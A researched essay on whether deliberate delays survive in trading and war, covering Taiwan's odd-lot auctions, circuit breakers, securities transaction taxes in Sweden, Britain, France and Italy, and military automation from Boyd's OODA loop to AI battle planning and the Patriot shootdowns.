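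The Taiwan Stock Exchange still trades some orders in batches. It opens and closes each day with an auction, and odd lots, which are orders for fewer than 1,000 shares, trade separately from ordinary orders in an auction every five seconds. Odd lots matter to small investors because 1,000 shares of the chipmaker TSMC cost NT$2.41 million in August 2026 (Tseng and Huang, 2026, *Intraday odd-lot trading to start with regular session from Dec. 7*). Taiwan News reports that the exchange wants to cut the interval to one second in July 2027, if regulators approve.

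### Batches that borrow their prices

Batch auctions became more popular in Europe while Taiwan was preparing to abandon them. Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, and many of these auctions last less than a second. Their use grew after the European Union limited trading in dark pools, and some of the traders affected by the limits moved to the auctions.

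These auctions depend on the continuous markets around them. Aldridge cites a 2019 review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which found that traders had pegged 99.9% of the orders in periodic auctions to prices set elsewhere. A pegged order's price moves with another price, such as the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on a continuous exchange. About 80% of the orders traded at that midpoint. If every exchange switched to such auctions, the orders would have no outside price to follow.

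The European auctions seem to reduce sniping. In *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, Zhang and Ibikunle linked them to lower adverse selection, but also to lower liquidity and less efficient prices. Traders decide for each order whether to use these auctions, so the auctions' growth shows that some people want to trade this way, but it is little evidence of whether a whole market could.

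### Pauses after the flash crash

Some compulsory delays have lasted. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by almost 1,000 points within minutes and then quickly recovered. According to Lin's *Regulatory Trends of High-Frequency Trading in International Markets*, this "flash crash" spread after a large institution sold index futures, which pushed down their price. Algorithms that trade on gaps between futures and shares then sold large volumes of shares, and soon there were many sellers and hardly any buyers.

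An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange in Chicago paused trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon afterwards, although a single case can't prove that the pause was the reason. Share exchanges had no common rule for pausing trading. The Taiwanese slides attribute the crash partly to this, because the same American share could trade on several exchanges that handled sharp price moves differently. If only one exchange slowed down, sellers could move to its competitors.

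The SEC therefore approved five-minute halts in individual shares across all American exchanges in June 2010. A later version, in force since 2013, also blocks trades outside a price band that moves with the market. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops the entire share market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

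Pauses probably need to last minutes rather than seconds to have much effect on a crash. In *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan (2019) took orders from a continuous market and worked out how they would have traded in batches. One-second batches gave nearly the same trades and prices as the continuous market, while one-minute batches made crashes less severe. A pause of several minutes also gives people time to look at the price and change their minds, which neither a speed bump nor a five-second batch does.

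### Checking orders before they leave

In November 2010, the SEC also adopted a market access rule that requires brokers to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks block an order if it would break a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. Before the rule, some brokers let fast customers send orders straight to an exchange without these checks. Because the checks take time, a broker that introduced them alone risked losing those customers to a faster broker. The rule removed that disadvantage by covering every broker with access to an exchange.

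On 1 August 2012, shortly after the market opened, a trading algorithm at Knight Capital, a large American market maker, began sending large numbers of unintended orders after a faulty software update. The firm's checks were ineffective, and Lin puts the loss at more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

The market access rule already required Knight to check its orders, and Knight had a strong financial reason to do so, but its checks failed. The SEC later found that Knight's controls did not meet the rule and fined the company $12 million. A limit that compared Knight's total position with its capital could have stopped the orders early.

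### Why did the pauses last when the batches did not?

The best comparison is within Taiwan, which kept another delay on the day it dropped its five-second batches. If a share is about to trade more than 3.5% away from its average price over the previous five minutes, the exchange stops matching orders for two minutes. Investors can add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and a batch auction then sets the new price. The pause is 24 times as long as the old batch interval, but it affects only trades at unusual prices, while the batches delayed every order.

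A pause that interrupts trading too often can also fail. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its share markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed them twice in its first four trading days, as investors apparently hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator suspended it that week.

How often a delay interferes can't fully explain whether it survives, because the market access rule applies to every order. But the checks the rule requires take very little time, and all of a broker's American competitors have to make them too. Taiwan's batches lasted seconds, and the foreign exchanges it wanted to match had nothing like them during the trading day. Those exchanges did pause trading for sharp price moves, so Taiwan could keep its own pauses without looking unusual.

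The delays also differ in who gains from them. Knight's shareholders lost money from its mistake, and a crash can drive away an exchange's customers, so firms and exchanges have their own reasons to accept safeguards. Taiwan's batches mainly helped investors. Each saved only a few dozen Taiwan dollars on a large trade and would hardly have noticed it, while the exchange stood to attract more trading by ending the batches.

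## Do transaction taxes and minimum resting times drive trading elsewhere?

A government can slow trading by holding orders back, as Taiwan's exchange did. It can also tax each trade, to make rapid buying and selling unprofitable, or set a minimum resting time, during which a trader may not cancel an order. Traders who dislike such a rule may move to a place or product where it doesn't apply, which economists call migration. Sweden repealed its tax within eight years, after much of the trading had moved to avoid it. Britain has taxed share purchases for far longer and still does.

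### The case for sand in the wheels

In 1978 the economist James Tobin proposed a small tax on exchanging currencies, to "throw some sand in the wheels" of speculation. Joseph Stiglitz made a related case for taxing share trades in *Using Tax Policy to Curb Speculative Short-Term Trading* (1989). He imagined a lecture where a $100 bill falls beside each student's foot. If all the students waited until the end, each could pick up one bill. But a student who expects the others to wait can gain by grabbing their bills too, so they all bend down at once. Each still gets $100, but the lecture is interrupted. Traders who hurry to learn news a day early are often in the same position, because being first changes who makes the profit without increasing it.

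A tax might also make prices steadier. Barr and Sellin's *Throwing sand in the gears* describes Lawrence and Victoria Summers's argument that some investors buy when a share looks cheap, while others buy because its price is rising. If a tax mainly discourages the second group, prices should swing less. Opponents reply that a tax would also discourage traders who correct mistaken prices, and that prices are very volatile in markets with few trades, such as art and property.

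Both arguments depend on the tax falling mainly on people who trade often, which happens automatically when each trade is taxed. The table shows what a 0.1% tax on purchases costs an investor who regularly sells all their shares and buys others.

| How often the investor replaces its shares | Tax per year, as a share of the investment |
|---|---|
| Every ten years | 0.01% |
| Every year | 0.1% |
| Every month | 1.2% |
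| Every trading day (250 a year) | 25% |

The effect on a sniper is even greater. A sniper who pays $100.01 for a share worth $100.10 gains 9 cents but would owe 10 cents in tax. But a market maker that earns one cent a share would also owe 10 cents each time it bought. Governments therefore usually exempt market makers, which can leave a large gap in the tax because the same firms often quote prices and snipe.

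### Sweden taxed the broker

Sweden introduced its tax in January 1984, charging buyers and sellers of shares 0.5% each. Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, write that the tax's supporters disliked how much bright young people earned from work that seemed unproductive, but did not object to trading itself. In July 1986 Parliament doubled the rates, so an investor who bought shares and later sold them paid 2% in total.

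The tax applied to Swedish brokers' services, so a foreign investor could avoid it by using a broker in London. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction taxes and the behavior of the Swedish stock market*, found that 60% of trading in the eleven most active classes of Swedish shares moved to London after the rates doubled. By 1989 only 23% of trading in Ericsson, the most heavily traded Swedish company, took place in Stockholm.

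The shift was less dramatic on average across the large companies that Campbell and Froot examined. Stockholm's share of their trading fell from 61% in 1988 to 52% in 1991, and recovered only to 56% in the year after repeal. Because the data begin in 1988, they don't show how much trading already took place abroad before the tax. The slow recovery may mean that London would have won some of this business anyway. It may also mean that trading doesn't return quickly once brokers have built staff and expertise elsewhere.

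The trading records of large American institutions provide better evidence. Between 1987 and 1990, Sweden's legal tax rate for buying and selling shares stayed at 2%, but the average tax these institutions paid fell from 1.36% to 0.26%. They traded Swedish shares about as much as before, but had learned to avoid Swedish brokers.

Swedish investors found it harder to trade abroad, because they had to set up a company or home there and pay a tax on the money they moved. Campbell and Froot conclude that foreigners mostly traded elsewhere, while Swedes mostly traded less.

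### A tiny tax on bonds

In January 1989 Sweden extended the tax to bonds and other debt, at much lower rates. The tax on buying and selling a bond with at least five years to run was 0.03%, about a sixty-seventh of the rate on shares. Yet in the first week, bond trading was about 85% below its summer 1987 average, and trading in futures on bonds and bills was about 98% below. Options trading practically disappeared.

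One week in January is a poor sample, and much of the fall in futures trading came before the tax took effect, as traders prepared for it. But Barr and Sellin's annual figures also show that turnover in the money market, where governments and companies borrow for short periods, fell from about 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989. Trading rose again after the government abolished the tax on debt in April 1990, so the tax probably caused at least part of the fall.

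Hardly any of this trading went abroad, because traders could avoid the tax more easily at home. Two parties could replace a taxed futures contract with an untaxed forward-rate agreement, a private contract that fixes a future interest rate and pays almost the same amounts. By mid-1989, traders had standardised these agreements to expire on the same dates as the futures. Some bond trading moved to untaxed debentures and variable-rate notes. Traders could switch because they can bet on interest rates with any contract that tracks them, whereas owning part of Ericsson requires Ericsson shares.

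The finance ministry had expected the tax on debt to raise 1,500 million kronor a year, but it raised about 50 million. The tax also threatened to increase the government's borrowing costs, since investors pay less for bonds that are hard to resell. The government halved the tax on shares in January 1991 and ended it that December. It cited the harm to small investors and smaller companies, and the need for the Stockholm exchange to compete in a more integrated Europe. The budget was also balanced by then, so the government needed the money less.

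### Britain taxes the change of owner

Britain's stamp duty on shares has been 0.5% since October 1986, and the buyer pays it. Unlike the Swedish tax, it applies to the transfer of shares in British companies, so a buyer in New York who uses an American broker owes the same as one in London. Buyers have a strong reason to pay, because the company's register determines legal ownership and the law ties registration to the tax.

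The American institutions that avoided most of the Swedish tax paid close to the full rate of British stamp duty. Stamp duty raised £830 million in the 1992–93 tax year, about three-quarters of what a 0.5% tax on all London trading in British shares would have raised. Sweden's tax on debt raised about 3% of what the finance ministry had forecast.

Some investors avoid stamp duty by depositing shares with a bank, which issues receipts that trade in their place. Trades in these receipts on American markets are free of the duty. To offset this, Britain charges 1.5% when the shares are deposited, three times the duty on an ordinary purchase. The receipts therefore still save money for anyone who expects more than three trades. In the second half of 1992, such receipts accounted for 16% of all trading in British companies.

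A contract for difference is more useful to a short-term trader. The trader and a broker agree that one will pay the other the change in a share's price. If the share rises from £10 to £11, the broker pays £1 a share, and if it falls to £9, the trader pays £1. The trader never owns the share, so there is no transfer to tax. The broker may buy real shares to cover its risk, but registered intermediaries are exempt from the tax.

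The broker charges interest on the value of the position, so the contract gets more expensive the longer a trader holds it. Suppose a trader wants £100,000 of shares, and the broker's interest rate is 2.5 percentage points a year higher than the rate the trader can earn on the unspent cash. Buying the shares incurs £500 in stamp duty, while the contract costs about £48 a week, so the contract is cheaper for about ten weeks. Someone who plans to keep the shares for years will usually buy them and pay the tax. The tax is therefore easiest to avoid for short-term traders, whom Tobin and Stiglitz wanted to slow down.

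Stamp duty has raised money reliably for decades, but it has missed the fastest traders and has not stopped the speed race. The London races that Aquilina and colleagues recorded in 2015 took place in shares subject to the tax. Profits in those races were about 0.02% of the value traded, so the 0.5% tax would have been about 25 times the winners' profits if they had paid it.

### Britain's new tax keeps the old design

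In July 2026 the British government published a draft law to replace stamp duty and its electronic counterpart with a single Securities Transfer Tax. Mayer Brown's *The New UK Securities Transfer Tax* (2026) notes that the main rate stays at 0.5% and the higher charge at 1.5%, so the change is not a tax cut. After the Budget of 28 October, Investment Week's *Stamp Duty on shares to be replaced by Securities Transfer Tax* (2026) reported that the change should come by late 2027.

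A&O Shearman's *Tax odyssey II* (2026) explains that the new tax will cover shares in companies incorporated in Britain, wherever the trade takes place or the buyer and seller live. For trades outside the main electronic settlement system, a company will generally not be allowed to register the new owner until the tax authority has acknowledged a tax return. The authority will acknowledge the return without waiting for payment, so the buyer can register the shares the same day.

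Traders can't avoid a tax of this design by choosing another exchange, but a company can respond by incorporating or listing elsewhere. The government seems to take this risk seriously. It has suspended the tax for three years on the shares of companies that have joined the London market since 27 November 2025, at an expected cost of about £50 million a year by the end of the decade. Investment Week's *Lack of stamp duty reform a 'missed opportunity'* (2026) reported complaints after the Budget from fund managers and others who wanted more.

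### France slowed some investors, but not day traders

In August 2012, France introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of shares in large French companies, and it raised the rate to 0.4% in April 2025. Like stamp duty, the tax applies wherever the trade takes place. But France taxes only the net increase in a buyer's holding at the end of the day. A firm that buys a million shares in the morning and sells them by the evening owes nothing, so the tax hardly affects high-frequency traders who close their positions every day.

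France's securities transaction tax exempted shares in smaller French companies and in foreign companies on the same exchange, so economists could measure its effects unusually well by comparing taxed shares with these two groups. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk made this comparison in *The impact of the French securities transaction tax on market liquidity*. They found that the tax reduced trading but found no significant effect on measures such as price impact, which is how far a trade of a given size moves the price.

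*Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2017) reported less favourable results. Shares moved from short-term to long-term investors, as supporters of such taxes hope. But lower trading volume made the shares harder to trade, and market quality fell moderately.

Some of the fall in trading may have occurred because investors bought early to avoid the tax. An investor who buys in July instead of August makes July busier and August quieter, but trades no less over the year. *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth, 2022) found strong evidence of such early purchases, but only weak evidence that trading stayed lower after allowing for short-run effects. The French tax doesn't seem to have driven away nearly as much trading as the Swedish tax did, but it also taxed frequent traders much less heavily.

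### Italy charges for changing your mind too fast

Italy began taxing purchases of its larger companies' shares in 2013. The law firm Ashurst notes that this tax, too, applies wherever the trade takes place. Italy also taxes derivatives based on those shares, according to Bird & Bird's *New Rules on the Tax Treatment of Dividends*. Contracts for difference therefore don't avoid tax as completely as they do in Britain, although the charges on them are much smaller than those on shares.

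A separate Italian charge covers orders that a computer changes or cancels within half a second. It applies only to the number of such orders above 60% of the firm's orders in a given share that day. Italy doubled its rates on 1 January 2026 (Clearstream, 2026).

| What Italy taxes | Rate until the end of 2025 | Rate since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought on an exchange | 0.1% | 0.2% |
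| Shares bought elsewhere | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Orders changed or cancelled too quickly | 0.02% | 0.04% |

Suppose a firm sends 1,000 orders worth €10,000 each and cancels 900 of them within half a second. The first 600 cancellations are free, and the other 300 cost €4 each, or €1,200 in total. A firm that earns a hundredth of a percent on a completed trade makes €1 from an order of this size, so it can't often afford to pay €4 for a cancellation. It can avoid the charge by waiting slightly more than half a second before cancelling.

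Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian financial newspaper, reported that the doubling was meant to discourage speculation by algorithms and should bring in another €337.3 million a year. These aims conflict for quick cancellations, because if the charge stops them, it raises nothing from them. Most of the revenue has to come from people who keep buying shares, including those who buy and hold.

### The European tax that stalled

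If every country in a region taxed the same trades at the same rate, traders would save no tax by moving between them. The European Commission proposed such a tax for the whole European Union in 2011. When some governments refused, it tried again in 2013 with eleven willing countries. Baert's *Financial transaction tax (FTT)* lists the proposed minimum rates as 0.1% for most trades and 0.01% for derivatives. All the participating countries had to agree. Estonia left in 2016, and the remaining ten never reached agreement.

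In October 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal within six months. The Council of the European Union's *ECOFIN report on tax issues* (2026) lists it among proposals that the Commission no longer considered in the general interest, partly for lack of progress. The law firm Loyens & Loeff noted in 2026 that the withdrawal would become formal only when published in the EU's Official Journal.

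At least seven EU countries have their own transaction taxes, according to the European Parliament's *A coherent tax framework for the EU's financial sector* (2026), and they haven't coordinated the rates or rules. France and Italy could tax foreign buyers of their companies' shares without a common tax. A common tax would have mattered more for bonds and derivatives, where Sweden found that traders could easily switch to something else.

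### Orders that nobody may cancel

A minimum resting time goes further than the Italian charge, because traders cannot pay to cancel an order sooner. Its supporters want to stop traders from filling the market with orders that vanish before anyone can accept them. An investor who sees an offer at $100.01 would know it will still be there in half a second, unless somebody else takes it first.

Snipers can also take advantage of a minimum resting time. Suppose that a market maker offers shares at $100.01, and news raises their value to $100.10 a tenth of a second later. With a resting time of half a second, the market maker has to leave the old offer in place for another four-tenths of a second. Snipers still race each other to buy at the old price, but the market maker can't try to cancel the offer before they arrive. IEX's speed bump has the opposite effect, because it gives a quote time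 to change before a sniper's order arrives.

How much this costs depends on how often the market maker needs to change its price. If it posts a new quote every two seconds, a half-second rule locks the quote for a quarter of the time. In the earlier example with five equally fast firms, the market maker lost 80% of the races when the price jumped. It now loses every race that begins while its quote is locked, so it loses 85% of races overall. If each loss stays the same size, its income from investors has to rise from $900 an hour to about $956 to make quoting as profitable as sniping again. A market maker that needs to change its price every half-second is always locked, so it loses every race and needs $1,125 an hour.

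A minimum resting time does little damage in a calm market, where quotes can stay unchanged for minutes. It does more when prices are moving quickly and investors most need somebody to trade with. A market maker can protect itself by quoting a wider spread, offering fewer shares or moving to an exchange without the rule.

In October 2012 the British government's Foresight review, *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets*, opposed minimum resting times. The academics it consulted doubted that the rule would help, because it favours traders who take prices over those who offer them. In the same month, the European Parliament voted to require every order to remain in place for at least half a second. The EU's final law of 2014 dropped this requirement. Instead, it made exchanges limit the number of orders a firm may send for each completed trade, and let them charge more for orders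 that firms cancel quickly.

A few trading venues have tried something similar by choice. In 2009 EBS, a currency trading platform for banks, began requiring quotes to last at least 250 milliseconds. In 2018 the American exchange Nasdaq offered an optional order that waited half a second before it could trade, and then traded only with others that had also waited. This avoided the problem with a compulsory resting time, because no sniper could hit the order during the wait. Even so, Nasdaq cut the wait to 10 milliseconds in 2020, evidently because investors found half a second longer than necessary.

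### What decides whether trading moves

The size of a tax is a poor predictor of how much trading it will drive away. Sweden's 0.03% tax on bonds damaged the taxed market more than Britain's 0.5% tax on shares did. The differences in the next table matter more than the rate.

| Rule | What it applies to | Easiest way out | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish tax on shares | The services of Swedish brokers | A broker in London | Swedish brokers |
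| Swedish tax on debt | Particular kinds of security | A similar contract that isn't taxed | Swedish brokers |
| British stamp duty | A change in who owns a British company's shares | A contract for difference | The company's registrar, by refusing to record the buyer |
| French tax | Shares a buyer has added by the end of the day | Selling before the day ends | The bank or broker that handles the purchase |
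| Minimum resting time | Orders on a particular exchange | Another exchange | The exchange's computers |

An exchange can enforce a minimum resting time perfectly on its own computers and still lose trading to a competitor. A law that covers every exchange in a country prevents traders from avoiding the rule at another domestic exchange, but they can still use foreign exchanges or private contracts. Britain's registrars can enforce a transaction tax much more widely, because a buyer who wants a vote, a dividend and a legal claim to the shares eventually has to appear on the register.

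Delays usually aren't backed by a rule like this. A trade that avoided Taiwan's five-second wait by taking place in New York was still valid. In principle, a country could refuse to register shares bought on an exchange that doesn't make orders wait, which would extend the delay as far abroad as stamp duty. But the traders in the greatest hurry are those who don't intend to own the shares, and they could keep using contracts for difference.

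## Does the faster side win wars?

Armed forces have a strong reason to remove any delay that helps the enemy. Unlike traders, who can often avoid a delay by making the same trade in another country, they can't choose a slower opponent or undo a defeat caused by waiting. Many officers trace the idea that faster decisions win wars to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who died in 1997, although his own theory involved more than speed.

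### What Boyd meant by getting inside the loop

In his briefings, collected as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), Boyd describes each side in a conflict as repeatedly observing (gathering information), orienting (working out what it means), deciding and acting. This cycle is called the OODA loop.

Boyd's idea grew out of air combat, and one of his examples is the American F-86 against the Soviet-built MiG-15 over Korea. The MiG could climb faster, but the F-86 pilot had a better view and could switch between manoeuvres more quickly. A pilot who keeps switching manoeuvres forces the opponent to respond to a situation that has already changed.

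Boyd advised operating at a faster tempo than the enemy "or, better yet", getting inside the enemy's loop, so that the enemy becomes too confused to respond sensibly. A side can do this by being quick, but also by slowing its enemy down with hidden movements or false signals. Boyd thought the outnumbered Mongols had done it with mobility and good communications, as well as propaganda and terror.

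Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop, because it shapes how a side observes, decides and acts. Suppose two commanders see enemy trucks driving away from the front. One decides within five minutes that the enemy is retreating, and attacks into an ambush. The other takes an hour to notice that the trucks are empty, and stays put. Going through the loop faster wouldn't have helped the first commander, who had mistaken the trucks' departure for a retreat.

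Boyd also warned that rapid action without harmony between units ends in chaos. He complained that the American response to failures of command was to buy more sensors, computers and satellites. He preferred officers who had trained together and trusted each other enough to act without detailed orders. This would save time by removing approvals from above, so Boyd opposed some deliberate delays too.

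### How the theory became a race

Boyd talked about operating inside the OODA loop from at least the mid-1970s, but according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he didn't sketch it until the 1990s. In 1995, a colleague turned his pencil draft into a computer graphic. The colleague recalls in Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) that they argued mostly about the arrows inside the orientation box.

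Boyd's ideas spread in a simpler form. *Warfighting*, the manual the US Marine Corps published in 1989 under his influence, says that whoever consistently decides and acts faster gains a tremendous and often decisive advantage. INFORMS (2010), an operations research society, noted that people often reduce Boyd's work to "the shorter OODA loop always wins."

In Boyd's version, a delay is harmful only if the enemy can use the time, and it may be worthwhile if it corrects a mistaken view of the battle. The short version of his theory treats every delay as a loss.

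### From faster machines to fewer human decisions

John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, took the race to its limit. Their article "On Hyperwar", which C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) described soon after it appeared, imagines autonomous weapons fighting without waiting for people to decide. The argument is clearest in Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, and runs roughly as follows:

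1. A war consists of a huge number of tasks in perception, decision and action, many of them happening at once.
2. AI can do these tasks faster than people, and will eventually do them better.
3. A small automated force can therefore outmanoeuvre a much larger one and outnumber it at critical points.
4. An enemy with a much slower loop can't respond.
5. Armed forces will therefore hand most decisions to machines.

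To illustrate the second step, Husain divides a battlefield into a grid. A computer calculates the balance of forces in every square and plans moves that do the most damage for the smallest losses. No human commander could follow thousands of these calculations as they change.

The other steps don't give the last one enough support. A faster machine is a reason to remove a human decision only if that decision delays everything else, the delay changes the outcome, and the machine's mistakes would do less harm than the wait. All three conditions may well hold for moving drones between squares on the grid, but not for deciding whether to invade a neighbouring country.

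Husain and Allen accept part of this, because they expect people to keep giving "broad, high-level inputs" while machines make thousands of smaller decisions. But they expect people to have very little time to intervene. The speakers at a talk summarised by NSI, a research firm, expected the time needed to complete the loop to fall almost to zero. Husain also has a commercial interest in armed forces buying AI, and some of his best evidence comes from tasks that suit AI. In 2020 an AI system beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, where fractions of a second matter, but that is little evidence of how to plan a campaign.

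### Which tasks turn on seconds?

The time available for a military decision ranges from less than a second to several months. The times below are rough, and any task can have exceptions.

| Task | Time before waiting changes the outcome | Can a person check each decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an anti-tank rocket | Less than a second | No |
| Last-ditch defence of a ship against a missile | A few seconds | No |
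| Jamming a radar, or evading jamming | Seconds or less | No |
| Blocking malicious software as it spreads | Seconds to minutes | Rarely |
| Attacking a missile launcher that can drive away | Minutes | Briefly |
| Choosing a bridge or headquarters to attack | Hours to days | Yes |
| Planning a campaign | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Deciding to go to war | Usually days to months | Yes |

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres to a ship in five seconds. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) uses the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends American warships at close range, as an example of how reaction times can make human control a liability. The crew can decide in advance when to switch the gun on, but can't approve each shot.

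An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, puts automatic responses to cyber and electronic attacks in the same group, because human involvement would cause critical delays. Other cyber defence is slower. A machine may block a suspicious program in a fraction of a second, but people can take weeks to find out who wrote it.

Target choice is harder to classify because some targets move. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that after finding a mobile missile launcher, the attacker still has to send its location to a weapon and get the weapon there, and by then the launcher may have left. Saving a minute on the decision is valuable if the weapon takes two minutes to arrive, but makes little difference if it takes an hour.

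A few seconds almost never matter in deciding whether to go to war. The main exception is a warning of nuclear attack, which could leave a leader only minutes to respond.

### What the Air Force measured in 2025

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which compared people and AI at planning. In the second and third, six company teams and one Air Force team built software to help the officers who direct air battles.

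The task in the second experiment was to choose which available weapon should attack each target. The third experiment, which included officers from the United States, Canada and Britain, required longer plans that took account of fuel, risk, timing and routes. Organisers had to add the effects of bad weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include them.

| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
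| Second experiment: options produced | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
| Third experiment: time to produce options | About 19 minutes | Less than a minute |
| Third experiment: options that were viable | 48% | 97% for the best tools |

Speed is of little use without accuracy, and accounts of the second experiment differ on how accurate the software was. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, rates it about equal to people. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that not all the AI's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather, and a hurried reviewer is most likely to miss mistakes of this kind.

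Henley says in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the third experiment went better. However, part of the gap between the 97% and 48% scores comes from comparing the best tools with the average for people. One officer who used the tools described some of their output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. The scores also measure whether a plan was workable, not whether the side with faster plans would win.

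In the second experiment, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, too many for a person to check in that time. At one minute per option, checking one company's output would take more than 100 hours. But a commander needs only one good plan per problem, and spending ten minutes on the best option for each would take about three and a half hours.

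Whether a ten-minute check is an acceptable delay depends on how long the rest of the attack takes. The next table uses the planning times from the second experiment and two invented travel times for the weapon.

| | Weapon takes two hours to arrive | Weapon takes five minutes to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| People make the plan | 136 minutes | 21 minutes |
| AI plans, then a person checks for ten minutes | 130 minutes | 15 minutes |
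| AI plans and nobody checks | 120 minutes | 5 minutes |

A side that checks its AI's plans is faster than one that plans by hand, whether the weapon takes two hours or five minutes. Compared with a rival that doesn't check its AI's plans, it takes about 8% longer with the two-hour weapon and three times as long with the five-minute one. Faster weapons therefore put more pressure on human review than faster planning does by itself.

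### Why Ukraine automated its drones

The war in Ukraine suggests that armies may automate for reasons other than speed. A person steers most small attack drones by radio, and jamming can break the link before the drone reaches its target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, hitting one target takes about 1.3 drones instead of nearly 7. The operator typically still picks the target, and software steers the final approach.

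Both sides also began flying drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable adds weight and can snag, but it lets a person steer the drone all the way to its target. An army that was automating mainly to save seconds would have little use for these drones.

Burgess Laird expected jamming to encourage autonomy. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), he noted that remote-controlled drones suffer from slow connections and jamming, while autonomous ones can operate without a link. Jamming threatens human review even when neither side is racing to act first. If a drone must wait for approval while the enemy is blocking the signal, the approval may never come.

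Speed has mattered in Ukraine too. Press reports in 2022 said Ukrainian software that assigns targets to artillery had cut the time between spotting a target and firing from about 20 minutes to one. People still chose what to fire at, so most of the saving came from passing information faster. But both armies found targets quickly, and the war was still going on more than three years after it began.

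### Does history support Boyd?

Boyd's favourite modern case was the German defeat of France in 1940. German commanders often acted before French orders could reach the front, and the headquarters of the French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, had no radio. Slowness did the French great harm, but it came mostly from communication delays, which gave nobody extra time to check a decision. The case therefore provides little evidence about the value of deliberate delay.

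A year later the German army advanced even further into the Soviet Union, surrounded whole armies, and still lost the war. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, then spent years fighting an insurgency. Speed can win battles and campaigns without deciding what happens afterwards. Boyd's briefings mostly cover fast winners, so they can't show how often fast sides lose. The faster side is also often better trained or equipped, which makes it hard to tell how much speed contributed.

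In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), Stephen Robinson argues that Boyd's history relied too heavily on German generals who exaggerated their skill after the Second World War, and on the British writer Basil Liddell Hart, who helped spread their stories. Boyd's list of sources does include several of these generals' memoirs.

Jim Storr, a former British army officer, objected that armies don't work in loops, because they observe and act all the time and make major decisions only occasionally. If so, it is unclear what a shorter loop would mean for a division of 15,000 soldiers, even if the idea fits two pilots in a dogfight. Boyd's final diagram partly addresses this by letting orientation guide action directly, without a separate decision each time, but the popular four-step circle omits this link.

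### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar, and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another mistook an American Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed the pilot.

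A short delay would probably have saved the two lives lost when a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry also concluded that if they had held their fire, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

If the missile had been real, the same delay could have killed the Patriot's crew. The frequency of that danger depends on how many real missiles there are. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later compared some 41,000 coalition flights with nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. A system that misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile on one flight in 10,000 would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. If a crew fired at every alarm, almost a third of its targets would be friendly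 aircraft.

Air defence has the strongest case for speed of any task in the table, but the fastest response can still be wrong. Better identification would help more than a fixed delay, because crews could hold fire against friendly aircraft and still fire at real missiles without waiting.

### When two automated forces meet

The Patriot's mistakes ended after one shot because the aircraft belonged to allies. If they had belonged to a hostile state with its own automatic weapons, those weapons might have fired back. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, calls this danger a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash of 2010.

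Suppose two navies set their drones to return fire automatically. A sensor on one side mistakes a flare for a missile launch, and that side's drones fire. If each exchange takes five seconds and reaching a political leader takes ten minutes, there is time for 120 exchanges before anyone can order a stop, and most forces would run out of drones before then.

During the flash crash, the futures exchange could pause trading for everyone at once, but nobody can pause both sides of a war. A side that stops alone leaves its drones exposed, and Laird, the RAND researcher, warns that autonomous weapons might treat the enemy's restraint as a chance to attack rather than a chance to talk.

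The two sides can reduce this danger without slowing their defences. A ship can shoot down an incoming missile at once but wait for a person to decide whether to fire back at whoever launched it. Delaying the return fire is much less risky than delaying the interception, provided the ship's weapons can survive until the person decides.

No flash war has happened, so the case for worrying about one rests on reasoning and analogy. Horowitz makes the related argument that faster conventional war could make leaders fear losing before they had time to think, which would tempt them to let officers launch nuclear weapons without asking, or to fire on warning of an attack. NTI's *Risky Business* restates Horowitz's point as fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory. This is the security dilemma again, because each side's faster defence gives the other less time.

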